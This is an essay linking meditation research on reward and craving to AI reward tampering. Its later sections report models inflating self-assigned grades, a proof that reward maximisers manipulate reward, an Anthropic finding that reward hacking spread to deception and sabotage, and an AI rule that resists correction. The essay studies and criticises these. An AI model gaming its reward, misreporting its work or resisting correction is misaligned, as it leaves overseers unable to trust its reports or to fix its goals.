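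This looks like wireheading in the oldest sense of the word, because reward activity rose although nothing good had happened. But the rise was moderate, despite the man's extreme descriptions. Hagerty and colleagues think that a small reward signal may feel intense when the rest of the cortex is quiet. If so, he could not have felt the same bliss while watching a toddler, whereas the nurse with the electrode could feel delighted throughout her shift.

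A study of one subject can show that something is possible, but not how common it is. The researchers recorded each state only once in the scanner, in a fixed order, so a single distraction could have changed the results. Another reward area, in the frontal cortex, was most active in the fourth jhāna, which meditators describe as less joyful than the second. No one tested whether the subject would give up food, money or sleep for the bliss. Hagerty and colleagues warn that meditation could do harm if it short-circuited the desire to get an education or work for long-term goals, but they had no evidence that their subject's meditation had done so.

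### Bliss as relief from habitual thought

In *Bridging the communication and cultural gap* (2013), Patricia Sharp, a psychologist at Bowling Green State University, proposes instead that meditation removes something that had been suppressing pleasure. She starts from experiments on dopamine cells. At first these cells fire strongly when an animal gets juice. Once a tone reliably predicts the juice, they stop responding to the juice because the reward is no longer better than expected.

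Sharp suggests that daydreams, plans and fantasies work in a similar way, which would make the ordinary daydreamer a kind of addict. A man imagines winning an argument with his boss and enjoys it. After a hundred repetitions the scene is so predictable that it gives him no pleasure, but he keeps replaying it out of habit. Because such thoughts fill most of the day, Sharp proposes that they continuously suppress dopamine and the brain's natural opiates. On this hypothesis, when meditation stops the thoughts, the suppression lifts and the person feels bliss.

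As evidence, Sharp cites a 2002 experiment in which experienced meditators' dopamine release rose by 65% while they meditated. That would also happen if they were stimulating their own reward systems, so it doesn't favour either explanation. Sharp also argues that drugs lose their effect with repetition, whereas meditators get better at producing bliss. This difference is real, but it shows only that jhāna is unlike a drug. The rats' electrode didn't seem to lose its effect either. The hypothesis also relies partly on dopamine causing pleasure, which is doubtful because L-DOPA doesn't raise people's ratings of pleasure. The body's natural opiates may be a better candidate.

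The two explanations lead to different predictions about ordinary pleasures such as food and company. These should also become more rewarding if a quiet mind releases reward signals that thought had blocked, but there is no reason to expect this if meditators have only learned to stimulate themselves.

### When the juice comes late

*Mindfulness meditation modulates reward prediction errors in a passive conditioning task* (Kirk and Montague, 2015) compared 28 meditators, mostly from a Zen centre, with 30 people who didn't meditate. The meditators had practised for about ten years on average. Everyone lay in a scanner and saw a yellow light, and six seconds later a pump squirted a little fruit juice into their mouths. After 45 repetitions, the researchers began to delay some deliveries by four seconds, so that people got no juice at the expected time and then got it unexpectedly.

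In the non-meditators, both surprises produced a clear response in the putamen, a region that helps the brain learn from rewards. In the meditators, the response was too weak to pass the usual statistical threshold. However, when the researchers compared the groups directly, the difference was fairly modest, and it was significant only when they restricted the analysis to the putamen.

The meditators' putamen responded to juice as strongly as non-meditators' did in the first round, before they had learned when to expect it, and they said afterwards that they liked the taste. Their reward prediction errors were weaker, but meditation may not be the cause, because people with unusually weak prediction errors might be more likely to take up Zen.

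In *Short-term mindfulness practice attenuates reward prediction errors signals in the brain*, Kirk, Pagnoni and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned beginners to three groups to test whether practice causes the change. Seventeen took an eight-week mindfulness course, 18 took another course of the same length, and 20 were only told to attend to their breath in the scanner. Only those who took the mindfulness course lacked the usual response to late juice.

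In a second experiment, 45 other beginners guessed whether a hidden card was higher or lower than the one they could see. They won a dollar if they were right and lost one if they were wrong. Someone with a 90% chance of being right can expect to win 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.80, so a win is only $0.20 better than expected. If her chance is 50%, she can expect to win nothing, so a win is $1 better than expected. Before training, the putamen's response varied with the odds in both groups. Eight weeks later, it still did in the control group, but not in the group that had learned mindfulness.

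This is good evidence that practice can change the reward signal, not only a person's reaction to it. All three groups in the juice experiment had learned what the yellow light meant, so the change doesn't clearly support the critics, even though the brain learns from prediction errors. The mindfulness group also responded more strongly to juice in the posterior insula, which registers sensations from the body, whether or not the juice was on time. The putamen usually responds less to juice once it is expected, but in this group it didn't, which fits Sharp's idea that prediction normally reduces pleasure.

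Kirk and colleagues speculate that trained people don't favour any one prediction, so nothing surprises them much. A woman on holiday in that frame of mind could enjoy a good hotel and notice a bad one without the disappointment that Hyvärinen's equation describes. But she might take longer to realise that a hotel was getting worse. The juice experiment couldn't test this, because participants only had to swallow.

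### Learning from gains and losses

Knytl and Opitz (2018), in *Meditation experience predicts negative reinforcement learning*, compared 23 meditators with 12 people who didn't meditate. The meditators had practised for between 4 and 4,004 hours, with a median of 260. Each person saw pairs of Japanese characters and had to learn by trial and error which one in each pair was better. Choosing the best character won ten points 80% of the time and lost ten points otherwise. Choosing the worst won only 20% of the time.

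The researchers then showed the characters in new pairs without feedback. Someone who had learned mainly from winning would choose the best character whenever it appeared, and someone who had learned mainly from losing would avoid the worst. Scalp electrodes had also recorded how differently the brain responded to losses and gains.

| | Non-meditators | Less experienced meditators | More experienced meditators |
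|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best character | 53% | 59% | 60% |
| Avoided the worst character | 64% | 59% | 55% |
| Difference in brain response to losses and gains | 4.1 microvolts | 2.7 microvolts | 1.1 microvolts |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what a critic would predict. The more experienced meditators picked the worst character in 45% of new pairs that included it, compared with 36% for non-meditators, and their brains distinguished less between good and bad news. This looks like a change in the signal itself rather than a calmer response to it. We would also expect this pattern in the meditator who listens calmly to her husband's complaints and carries on as before.

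But the groups did equally well overall, because the meditators seemed to make up for learning less from their losses by learning slightly more from their wins. Their brains still responded differently to losses and gains, though the signal was smaller. The sample was small. Years of experience accounted for only 14% of the variation in how well people avoided the worst character, and Knytl and Opitz looked for that link only after seeing the group results. They didn't assign anyone to meditate, so people who dwell less on losses may find it easier to keep meditating.

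The researchers suspect that meditation raises the background level of dopamine, because L-DOPA has a similar effect on people with Parkinson's disease, who learn more from good news and less from bad when they take it. However, a separate group of 27 experienced meditators blinked unusually rarely at rest, which is a sign of low dopamine.

*Brief mindfulness-based meditation enhances the speed of learning following positive prediction errors* reports a similar bias towards good news in people who had just meditated briefly. They adjusted faster after results that were better than expected than after results that were worse. They also gathered more evidence before choosing and tried more of the options, so they don't seem to have stopped caring about the task. If this bias grew over thousands of hours of meditation, it could make a person cheerful and slow to notice her failures, but nobody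 knows whether it does.

### Money, food and motivation

In *Adaptive neural reward processing during anticipation and receipt of monetary rewards*, Kirk, Brown and Downar (2015) scanned 34 meditators and 44 non-meditators during a task of the kind in which a signal shows how much money is at stake and the person then has to press a button quickly to win it. While waiting, the meditators had less activity than the non-meditators in the caudate nucleus, which is involved in anticipating rewards. When they received the money, a frontal area that registers value also responded less. The two groups performed the task equally well.

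This is roughly what Sotala's theory would predict, since the meditators seemed to want the money less but worked as effectively for it. But the task was short and pressing a button takes little persistence, so it can't show whether someone who cared less about money would still finish a tax return. *The effects of an 8-week mindful eating intervention on anticipatory reward responses* also points out that the two groups may have differed before any of the meditators began to practise.

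That trial scanned people before and after a course for those who wanted to change their eating habits. Afterwards, a midbrain response to the prospect of reward had fallen for food relative to money. A general numbing would have reduced the response to both. The change was greatest where people had wanted it, which supports recalibration instead. *Mindfulness-based treatment of addiction* describes a similar proposal by the psychologist Eric Garland, who thinks mindfulness moves value away from drugs and back to the natural pleasures a person enjoyed before becoming addicted. In support, the review cites experiments in which people liked food more after eating it mindfully, and one in which eight weeks of training made pleasant daily activities more rewarding. These findings also fit Sharp's hypothesis.

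Experiments on motivation and guilt are less favourable to meditation. In 2018, Andrew Hafenbrack and Kathleen Vohs reported that a short meditation made people less motivated to do a task, although they performed it no worse. In 2022, Hafenbrack and colleagues reported that meditating on the breath made people feel less guilty about wrongs they had done and less inclined to make amends. Guilt often moves people to repair harm, so relieving it may be bad for somebody else. But meditation focused on goodwill towards others led to more amends than breath meditation did. Sotala's view that losing distress gives a person no new values would explain why the content of the practice matters.

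Generosity can also be hard to interpret. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* raises the question of whether meditators who behave more generously care more about others or are just less attracted to money. Someone who gives away $50 because it no longer means much to her may be no more willing than before to give up an evening for a sick friend. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by asking for help that takes time or effort rather than money.

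### Calm reports and stress hormones

Martin's doctor said he was at peace while his girlfriend saw signs of strain. Creswell, Pacilio and colleagues (2014), in *Brief mindfulness meditation training alters psychological and neuroendocrine responses*, found what looks like a small version of the same gap in beginners. They randomly assigned 66 students to either three 25-minute meditation sessions or three poetry-analysis sessions. The students then gave a five-minute speech about why they would be good at an office job and counted backwards from 2,083 by 17s, before two evaluators trained to be cold and critical.

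The students who had meditated said they felt less stressed, but their saliva contained more cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. Across the whole sample, the stress students reported was almost unrelated to their cortisol (the correlation was −0.15, not significant), and other researchers often find the same thing in people who haven't meditated. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that meditation had hidden the stress from them.

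Cortisol also rises when people make an effort. Creswell and colleagues think the meditators may have been working harder to cope, in which case their reports were accurate. Alternatively, the training may have tired them, and they may have reported less stress because they thought they were supposed to. The researchers didn't measure anyone's response to stress before the training, so they couldn't see how it had changed.

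Four years later, several members of the team got the opposite result. In *Acceptance lowers stress reactivity*, Lindsay, Young and colleagues gave 153 stressed adults two weeks of smartphone training. One group learned to observe and welcome their sensations, a second only to observe them, and a third to use ordinary ways of coping, such as solving problems and looking at events differently. This time participants had to defend themselves against a false charge of shoplifting before doing the same arithmetic.

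The group that had learned acceptance had a smaller cortisol response than the other two groups, by 0.40 and 0.47 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small to medium differences. Its average systolic blood pressure during the test was 135, compared with 141 for those who only observed and 147 for those who learned coping. But all three groups reported about the same stress, roughly 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

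The two experiments together give little support to the idea that meditation systematically makes people underestimate their own strain. The second also suggests that not resisting an experience can reduce the body's reaction to it, and that observing it alone isn't enough. This fits theories in which craving is a form of resistance, although two weeks of lessons can't show what happens when craving ends.

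Neither experiment settles what happened to the doctor, whose trouble lasted days, not ten minutes. Gamaiunova and colleagues, in *Stress in meditation practitioners*, point out that researchers have concentrated on how strongly people react to stress and paid too little attention to how quickly they recover. To explain a case like his, a researcher would have to measure cortisol and sleep for several weeks after a bereavement and ask the person every day how well he thought he had slept.

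### Pain that bothers people less

Experiments on pain separate a signal from the response to it more clearly. *Mindfulness and Emotion Regulation*, a review, describes one in which Gard and colleagues applied painful stimuli to experienced meditators and other people. The two groups rated the pain as equally intense, but the meditators found it less unpleasant while meditating. They also had more activity in part of the insula and less in part of the prefrontal cortex, which doesn't look like a general shutdown of the brain.

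This closely matches the Buddha's two arrows. The meditators didn't rate the pain as weaker, which suggests that practice hadn't blocked the pain signal. They could still tell how strong the pain was, as a person with a rotting tooth would need to. But they knew the experimenters wouldn't injure them, so they had no reason to do anything about it. A harder test would be whether meditators go to the doctor as promptly as other people when a new pain might be serious.

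### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have given people regarded as awakened a task that could reveal wireheading. The participants in these studies range from students who had meditated for 75 minutes to a man with 6,000 hours of practice, and the researchers didn't select any of them for having lost their craving. If awakening is a sudden and permanent change, as lsusr describes it, even a clear trend among ordinary meditators may not apply to awakened people.

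Such an experiment could use a game like Knytl and Opitz's, with the winnings going to a charity that the player cares about. Halfway through, the character that had won 80% of the time would start to lose 80% of the time. If the odds hadn't changed, the chance of losing any three tries in a row would be less than 1% (0.2³ = 0.008), so an attentive player should soon grow suspicious.

The researcher would record how quickly awakened people switched to another character and ask them how well they thought they were doing. Their answers would separate players who hadn't noticed their losses from those who had noticed but carried on without switching. The second group might have stopped caring about the charity.

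The game could also repeat Olds's test with the hungry rat, which chose the current over food. Players who can enter jhāna at will would be free to do so, but the charity would lose money for every minute they spent there. A meditator who kept playing for the charity, despite being able to reach bliss in seconds, would have behaved differently from the rat.

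## Experiments on AI systems and what they imply for self-modification

Researchers can easily give a language model direct control over its reward signal and watch what it does, which no laboratory can do with a meditator. The model's reward during training is only a number, and the researchers decide where it comes from. Africa and Ting let two models set their own reward.

### Models that grade their own work

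The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both small by 2026 standards. Their tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The first two tasks have right answers. Africa and Ting scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Scores tend to be low because even a good summary shares only some of the reference's wording.

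They trained the models under three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answered, and its true score was its reward.
- **Honest:** the model answered and then graded its answer from 0 to 1. The true score was still the reward, so the grade had no effect.
- **Selfgrade:** the model received the same instructions as in Honest, but its grade was the reward.

Training lasted 500 rounds. In each round, the training program compared the reward with a running average of earlier rewards, and the difference served as a simple reward prediction error. If the reward was higher than the average, the program adjusted the model to make the same answer and grade more likely. A model could learn to cheat without planning to, because occasionally giving itself a high grade was enough for training to strengthen the habit.

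On summaries, when Llama graded itself (Selfgrade), its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When it received its true scores (Control), its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20, so it was about four times as accurate as when it graded itself.

Repeated high grades also nearly stop learning. Suppose the running average starts at 0.2 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward. The first grade of 1 is 0.8 above the average, so training changes the model substantially. After 22 such grades in a row, the gap is less than 0.08 (0.8 × 0.9²²), and training hardly changes the model, whatever it writes. Similarly, the woman who silenced her error signal after a bad holiday would have gone on booking the same hotel.

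### Why a sure reward beats honest work

Africa and Ting also prove that an agent that maximises the reward it observes will choose to manipulate that reward if it can. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action always brings a reward of 1 and is always available, and that honest work brings an average of at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that always takes the sure reward collects 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total for a discount factor γ. If the agent instead works honestly for one step and takes the sure reward from then on, it collects at most

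r + γ/(1 − γ)

Always taking the sure reward gives a total 1 − r larger than working honestly for the first step and then taking the sure reward. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the agent gets 10 by always taking the sure reward, at most 9.8 by working honestly for the first step, and at most 8 by always working honestly.

However, the proof predicts only that grades will rise, not that the work will be bad. A model under Selfgrade chooses its answer and its grade separately, so it can get the same reward by giving itself a 1 for an excellent summary or for nonsense. Mistral's grades did rise, yet it still got about 75% of its sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up. But correct sums earned no reward under Selfgrade, so Mistral may have kept a skill it already had, much as people in PNSE may get by on habit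 in a familiar job.

### Overconfidence without a motive

On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and by about 0.55 under Honest, where a high grade gained the model nothing. Control over the reward therefore accounts for only about 0.37 of that 0.92 inflation. On film reviews, the inflation was about 0.20 under Selfgrade and close to zero or negative under Honest.

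Both models were most overconfident on tasks where a good answer was hardest to define. People face the same difficulty when they judge how well they are coping, which is more like grading a summary than checking arithmetic. Martin's retired doctor may have misjudged his stress partly for this reason, regardless of how his meditation practice had affected him.

Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to inflate the grade, but Africa and Ting doubt that this will always be enough. A more capable model might recognise that its grades influence whether people trust it, whether a company releases it, or which data goes into its successor, and inflate them for those reasons. The experiment can't show whether larger models would do this, or whether they would resist inflating their grades in the first place.

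### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that learning to cheat can affect a model's behaviour beyond the task it cheated on. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to trick their reward systems could also start to deceive and sabotage. Strict instructions not to cheat made this more likely, according to the headline.

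A likely explanation is that a model that earns reward by breaking an explicit rule learns both the particular trick and a general tendency to break rules. The nearest human case would be a nurse who falsifies a chart to avoid a reprimand and finds the next lie easier. A meditator who reduces her own distress deceives nobody and breaks no rule, so we can learn little about her from the result. The result is more relevant to an AI system that alters its own reward without permission. Its developers couldn't assume that everything else about it would stay the same.

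### The proposal that AI should hold its goals lightly

Some researchers want to make AI systems more like awakened people. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested a prompt from a proposal that all three had helped to write in 2025. The proposal recommends four principles from Buddhist thought:

- mindfulness, or watching one's own reasoning for bias and harmful subgoals;
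- emptiness, or treating every goal and belief as provisional;
- non-duality, or not drawing a rigid line between oneself and others;
- boundless care, or wanting to relieve the suffering of all beings.

It argues that many feared AI disasters involve a system fixated on one goal, like a climber so intent on the summit that he steps over an injured man. By this reasoning, a system that held its goals lightly should notice when something else matters more and stop.

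The proposal expresses lightness as a number, α (alpha), which controls how much an agent relies on what it believed before:

new belief ∝ fit with the evidence × (old belief)^α

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant is 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) that it should see as many patients as possible. It then receives a complaint that would be six times as likely if this goal were wrong. With α = 1, the odds become 9 to 6, so the assistant is still 60% confident. With α = 0.5, the original odds first shrink to their square root, 3 to 1. The complaint then changes them to 3 to 6, and confidence falls to 33%.

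The assistant with α = 0.5 is easier to correct but also easier to fool, since a convincing forged complaint would have the same effect as a genuine one.

### Testing the contemplative prompts

In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 100 potentially harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. It answered each one without added instructions and again with several contemplative prompts. GPT-4o also scored the answers out of 100.

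| Prompt | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 59.4 | |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Emptiness, with a separate step for reflection | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The prompt with all four principles raised scores by 0.96 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average answer with that prompt would beat roughly 83% of the ordinary answers. The plain emptiness prompt was the one most directly about holding goals lightly, and it had the smallest effect, which wasn't statistically significant. The version with reflection did better, but it also asked the model to list possible harms and ethical considerations, so care for others seems to have helped more than holding goals lightly did.

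The scoring favoured the contemplative prompts because they asked for compassion, and wisdom and empathy made up 30% of the score. A gain of 50 points on each of those two criteria alone would raise the total by 15, which is almost the whole effect. The comparison also lacked an equally long prompt on another subject, so the gain might have come partly from asking the model to stop and think.

A second test used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. The contemplative prompts made a model cooperate more and raised the players' combined score, with an effect of more than seven standard deviations. Standard deviations measure a difference against the usual spread, so the figure can be this large when the spread is small. If a model cooperated 50% of the time with a spread of 5 percentage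 points, and a prompt raised this to 90%, the effect would be eight standard deviations. The result is unsurprising, since telling a model that harming others harms the whole is close to telling it to cooperate.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues improved on these tests. They gave a 171-word prompt containing all four principles to eight models from six companies and sent each model 300 dangerous requests about science and medicine. They also used 250 harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Without these, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

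To account for this, they averaged the share of dangerous requests that a model handled safely and the share of harmless ones that it didn't fully refuse. A model that handles 50% of the dangerous requests safely and answers 95% of the harmless ones scores 72.5. If a prompt makes it refuse everything, its score falls to 50.

Without the contemplative prompt, three of the models already gave safe answers more than 90% of the time, and the other five did so between 36% and 72% of the time. The prompt sharply raised the share of safe answers among those five, and they refused only slightly more harmless requests. As a comparison, the researchers told the models, "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes." This also sharply raised the share of safe answers, but largely because the models refused many harmless requests too.

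This is better evidence than the 2025 scores, but the comparison prompts were single sentences, so length could still explain part of the difference, and the evidence comes from people who helped write the original proposal. *Toward Contemplative LLM* (Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a separate group is building to compare models and prompts, starting with mental health. The part that would test contemplative prompts was still under development, so the system has not yet provided an independent check.

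### Spiritual bliss between two copies

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also had copies of the same model talk to each other for 60 messages with no set topic. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that Claude models in such conversations drift towards profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual language, which it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Four of the seven models in the new study, including models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, reached this state within the first half of the conversation.

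The blissful language in such a conversation resembles the critics' picture of a meditator who has withdrawn into jhāna, but it doesn't show that a reward signal has gone up, because the training reward plays no part in the conversation. The models' later behavior is more informative. When the researchers placed a finished conversation before the dangerous requests, most models with room to improve gave safe answers more often. The Gemini and DeepSeek models did so without refusing harmless requests more often, so they could still tell dangerous requests from harmless ones and weren't indifferent as the nurse with the electrode would be.

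The improvement was larger after conversations that ended in bliss, but the blissful and non-blissful conversations came mostly from different models. On one DeepSeek model, a conversation about arithmetic also reduced harmful answers, so the spiritual content may matter less than a long, calm exchange. Grok refused about six times as many harmless requests after talking to itself, whether or not the conversation became blissful.

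Neither a prompt nor a conversation changes a model's weights (the stored numbers that training adjusts) or the reward used to train it, so these experiments can't show whether a contemplative model would tamper with its own reward. A researcher could test this by adding the prompt to Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition. The model might grade itself more modestly at first, but training would still reinforce every grade above the running average, so the prompt would probably only delay grade inflation.

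### Whose signal is it?

If you set your bathroom scale to read two kilos light, you mislead mainly yourself, and you may have a reason to. A grocer who adjusted the shop's scale would be tampering with something customers rely on, even if the grocer was pleased with the new readings.

A person's reward system mostly guides her own life, while an AI system's reward is meant to measure how well it serves other people. Africa and Ting distinguish the implemented reward, which the model receives, from the intended reward, which reflects how good its work really is and which the model never observes. When a model gives its own summaries a grade of 1, the grade is not evidence that readers got what they needed.

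An agent's approval of a change in its own values should carry less weight when the agent is an AI system than when it is a meditator. If a meditator has thought carefully about a change and wants it, that counts for a great deal, even if it doesn't settle the matter. Self-determination, one criterion for a legitimate change of values, also counts in her favour. But if an AI system directed a change in its values entirely on its own, its developers should worry.

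The contrast is one of degree. A nurse's distress helps her patients if it makes her check on them, and a parent's worry can protect a child. The more other people depend on a person's reactions, the closer she comes to the grocer's position. If some AI systems turned out to have welfare, their approval would deserve some weight, but the people relying on those systems would still be owed accurate measurements.

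### Three rules and a flawed goal

Suppose the hospital's developers wanted the assistant to put urgent cases first, but by mistake they trained it to maximise the number of patients seen. By favouring quick cases, it gets 40 people a day through the clinic. If it put urgent cases first, it would manage 25. Its developers could have given it one of three rules about changing itself:

| Rule | Faking its count of patients | Correcting the goal | Becoming better at the wrong goal |
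|---|---|---|---|
| Never modify yourself | Refuses to alter the count | Never does so itself | Refuses |
| Modify yourself only if your present values approve | Refuses, if it values real patients and not the count | Refuses | Accepts |
| Modify yourself only with authorization from those responsible | Refuses without permission | Accepts if asked | Accepts only if they approve |

Under the first rule, the assistant won't make things worse, but it won't repair the flaw. Its developers can still retrain it if the rule covers only changes the assistant makes to itself. If the rule also makes it resist changes by others, urgent patients will keep waiting as long as the hospital uses it. The rule is also hard to state, because any system that learns from experience is constantly changing, and someone has to decide which changes count.

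The second rule describes the realistic agent of the theorems on self-modification. It protects a bad goal as well as it protects a good one. The assistant would refuse a correction that, judged by its present values, would lower the daily result from 40 to 25. It would accept a change that raised the number to 45 by turning away complicated cases. An assistant with a flawed goal can therefore do more harm under this rule than if it had never changed.

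Under the third rule, the assistant can be corrected, but the result depends on its developers. Suppose the flawed goal is worth 50 to patients, the right goal 100, and a botched correction 0. If the developers get the change right 80% of the time, its expected value is 80, and they should make it. If they get it right only 40% of the time, its expected value is 40, and patients would be better off with the flawed goal. However, a botched correction needn't be permanent, because the assistant will accept another one, whereas a mistake under the second rule might not be correctable.

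The developers first have to notice that something is wrong. If they judge the assistant by its own reports, they may approve the wrong changes, since even the models under Honest were overconfident about their summaries. The hospital would do better to count how many patients got sicker while they waited. It also has to decide who is responsible, because a manager paid by the number of patients might be satisfied with 40 a day even if someone is having a heart attack in the waiting room.

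The outside check in the third rule can also apply to people, although nobody has that kind of authority over an adult's values. The nurse who asks her colleague and her sister to watch for signs of neglect still makes the decision herself, but she no longer relies only on her own report.

### Accepting correction or ceasing to care

An agent that held its goals lightly would have no reason to fight a correction, which might make it seem ideal for the third rule, but the same is true of an agent that cared about nothing.

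The two conditions are close because the same number, α, controls both. The 2025 proposal draws on active inference, a theory in which goals, like desires in Sotala's account, are a kind of prediction. Suppose an agent that wants its patients to recover gives recovery a weight of 0.9 and decline a weight of 0.1. With α = 0.5, these become 0.75 and 0.25. With α = 0, both are 0.5, and the agent has no preference between them. Lowering α therefore makes the agent both more willing to reconsider its goals and less concerned about achieving them.

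The proposal includes boundless care partly because emptiness and non-duality may not produce good motives on their own. But if care for others is as provisional as everything else, a clever argument could weaken it too. If it is exempt, the agent has at least one fixed goal, which the developers must specify correctly. The contemplative prompt also made models' answers more likely to include the claim that truth is relative. The answers were safer as well, but nobody tested whether a persistent user could exploit this relativism.

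*Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that a safe superintelligence must not be attached to its own survival. It cites Buddhist arguments that an agent can give up attachment to itself and still pursue goals. It also asks whether Claude's seemingly detached answers reflect real indifference to being shut down or a trained manner that covers a suppressed preference for continuing to exist. The paper concludes that measuring what the model writes can't settle this question.

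Behaviour could still reveal whether an agent had stopped caring about its work. Hudson's shutdown example shows that an agent can in principle accept correction without caring any less. Suppose the hospital changed its assistant's goal. An assistant that still cared about patients would work as hard for the new goal as for the old one. Before the change, it might also have reported that a man with chest pain had been waiting two hours. An indifferent assistant would accept the change just as readily, but it wouldn't have mentioned the man. It would also have taken instructions from an intruder as willingly as from the hospital.
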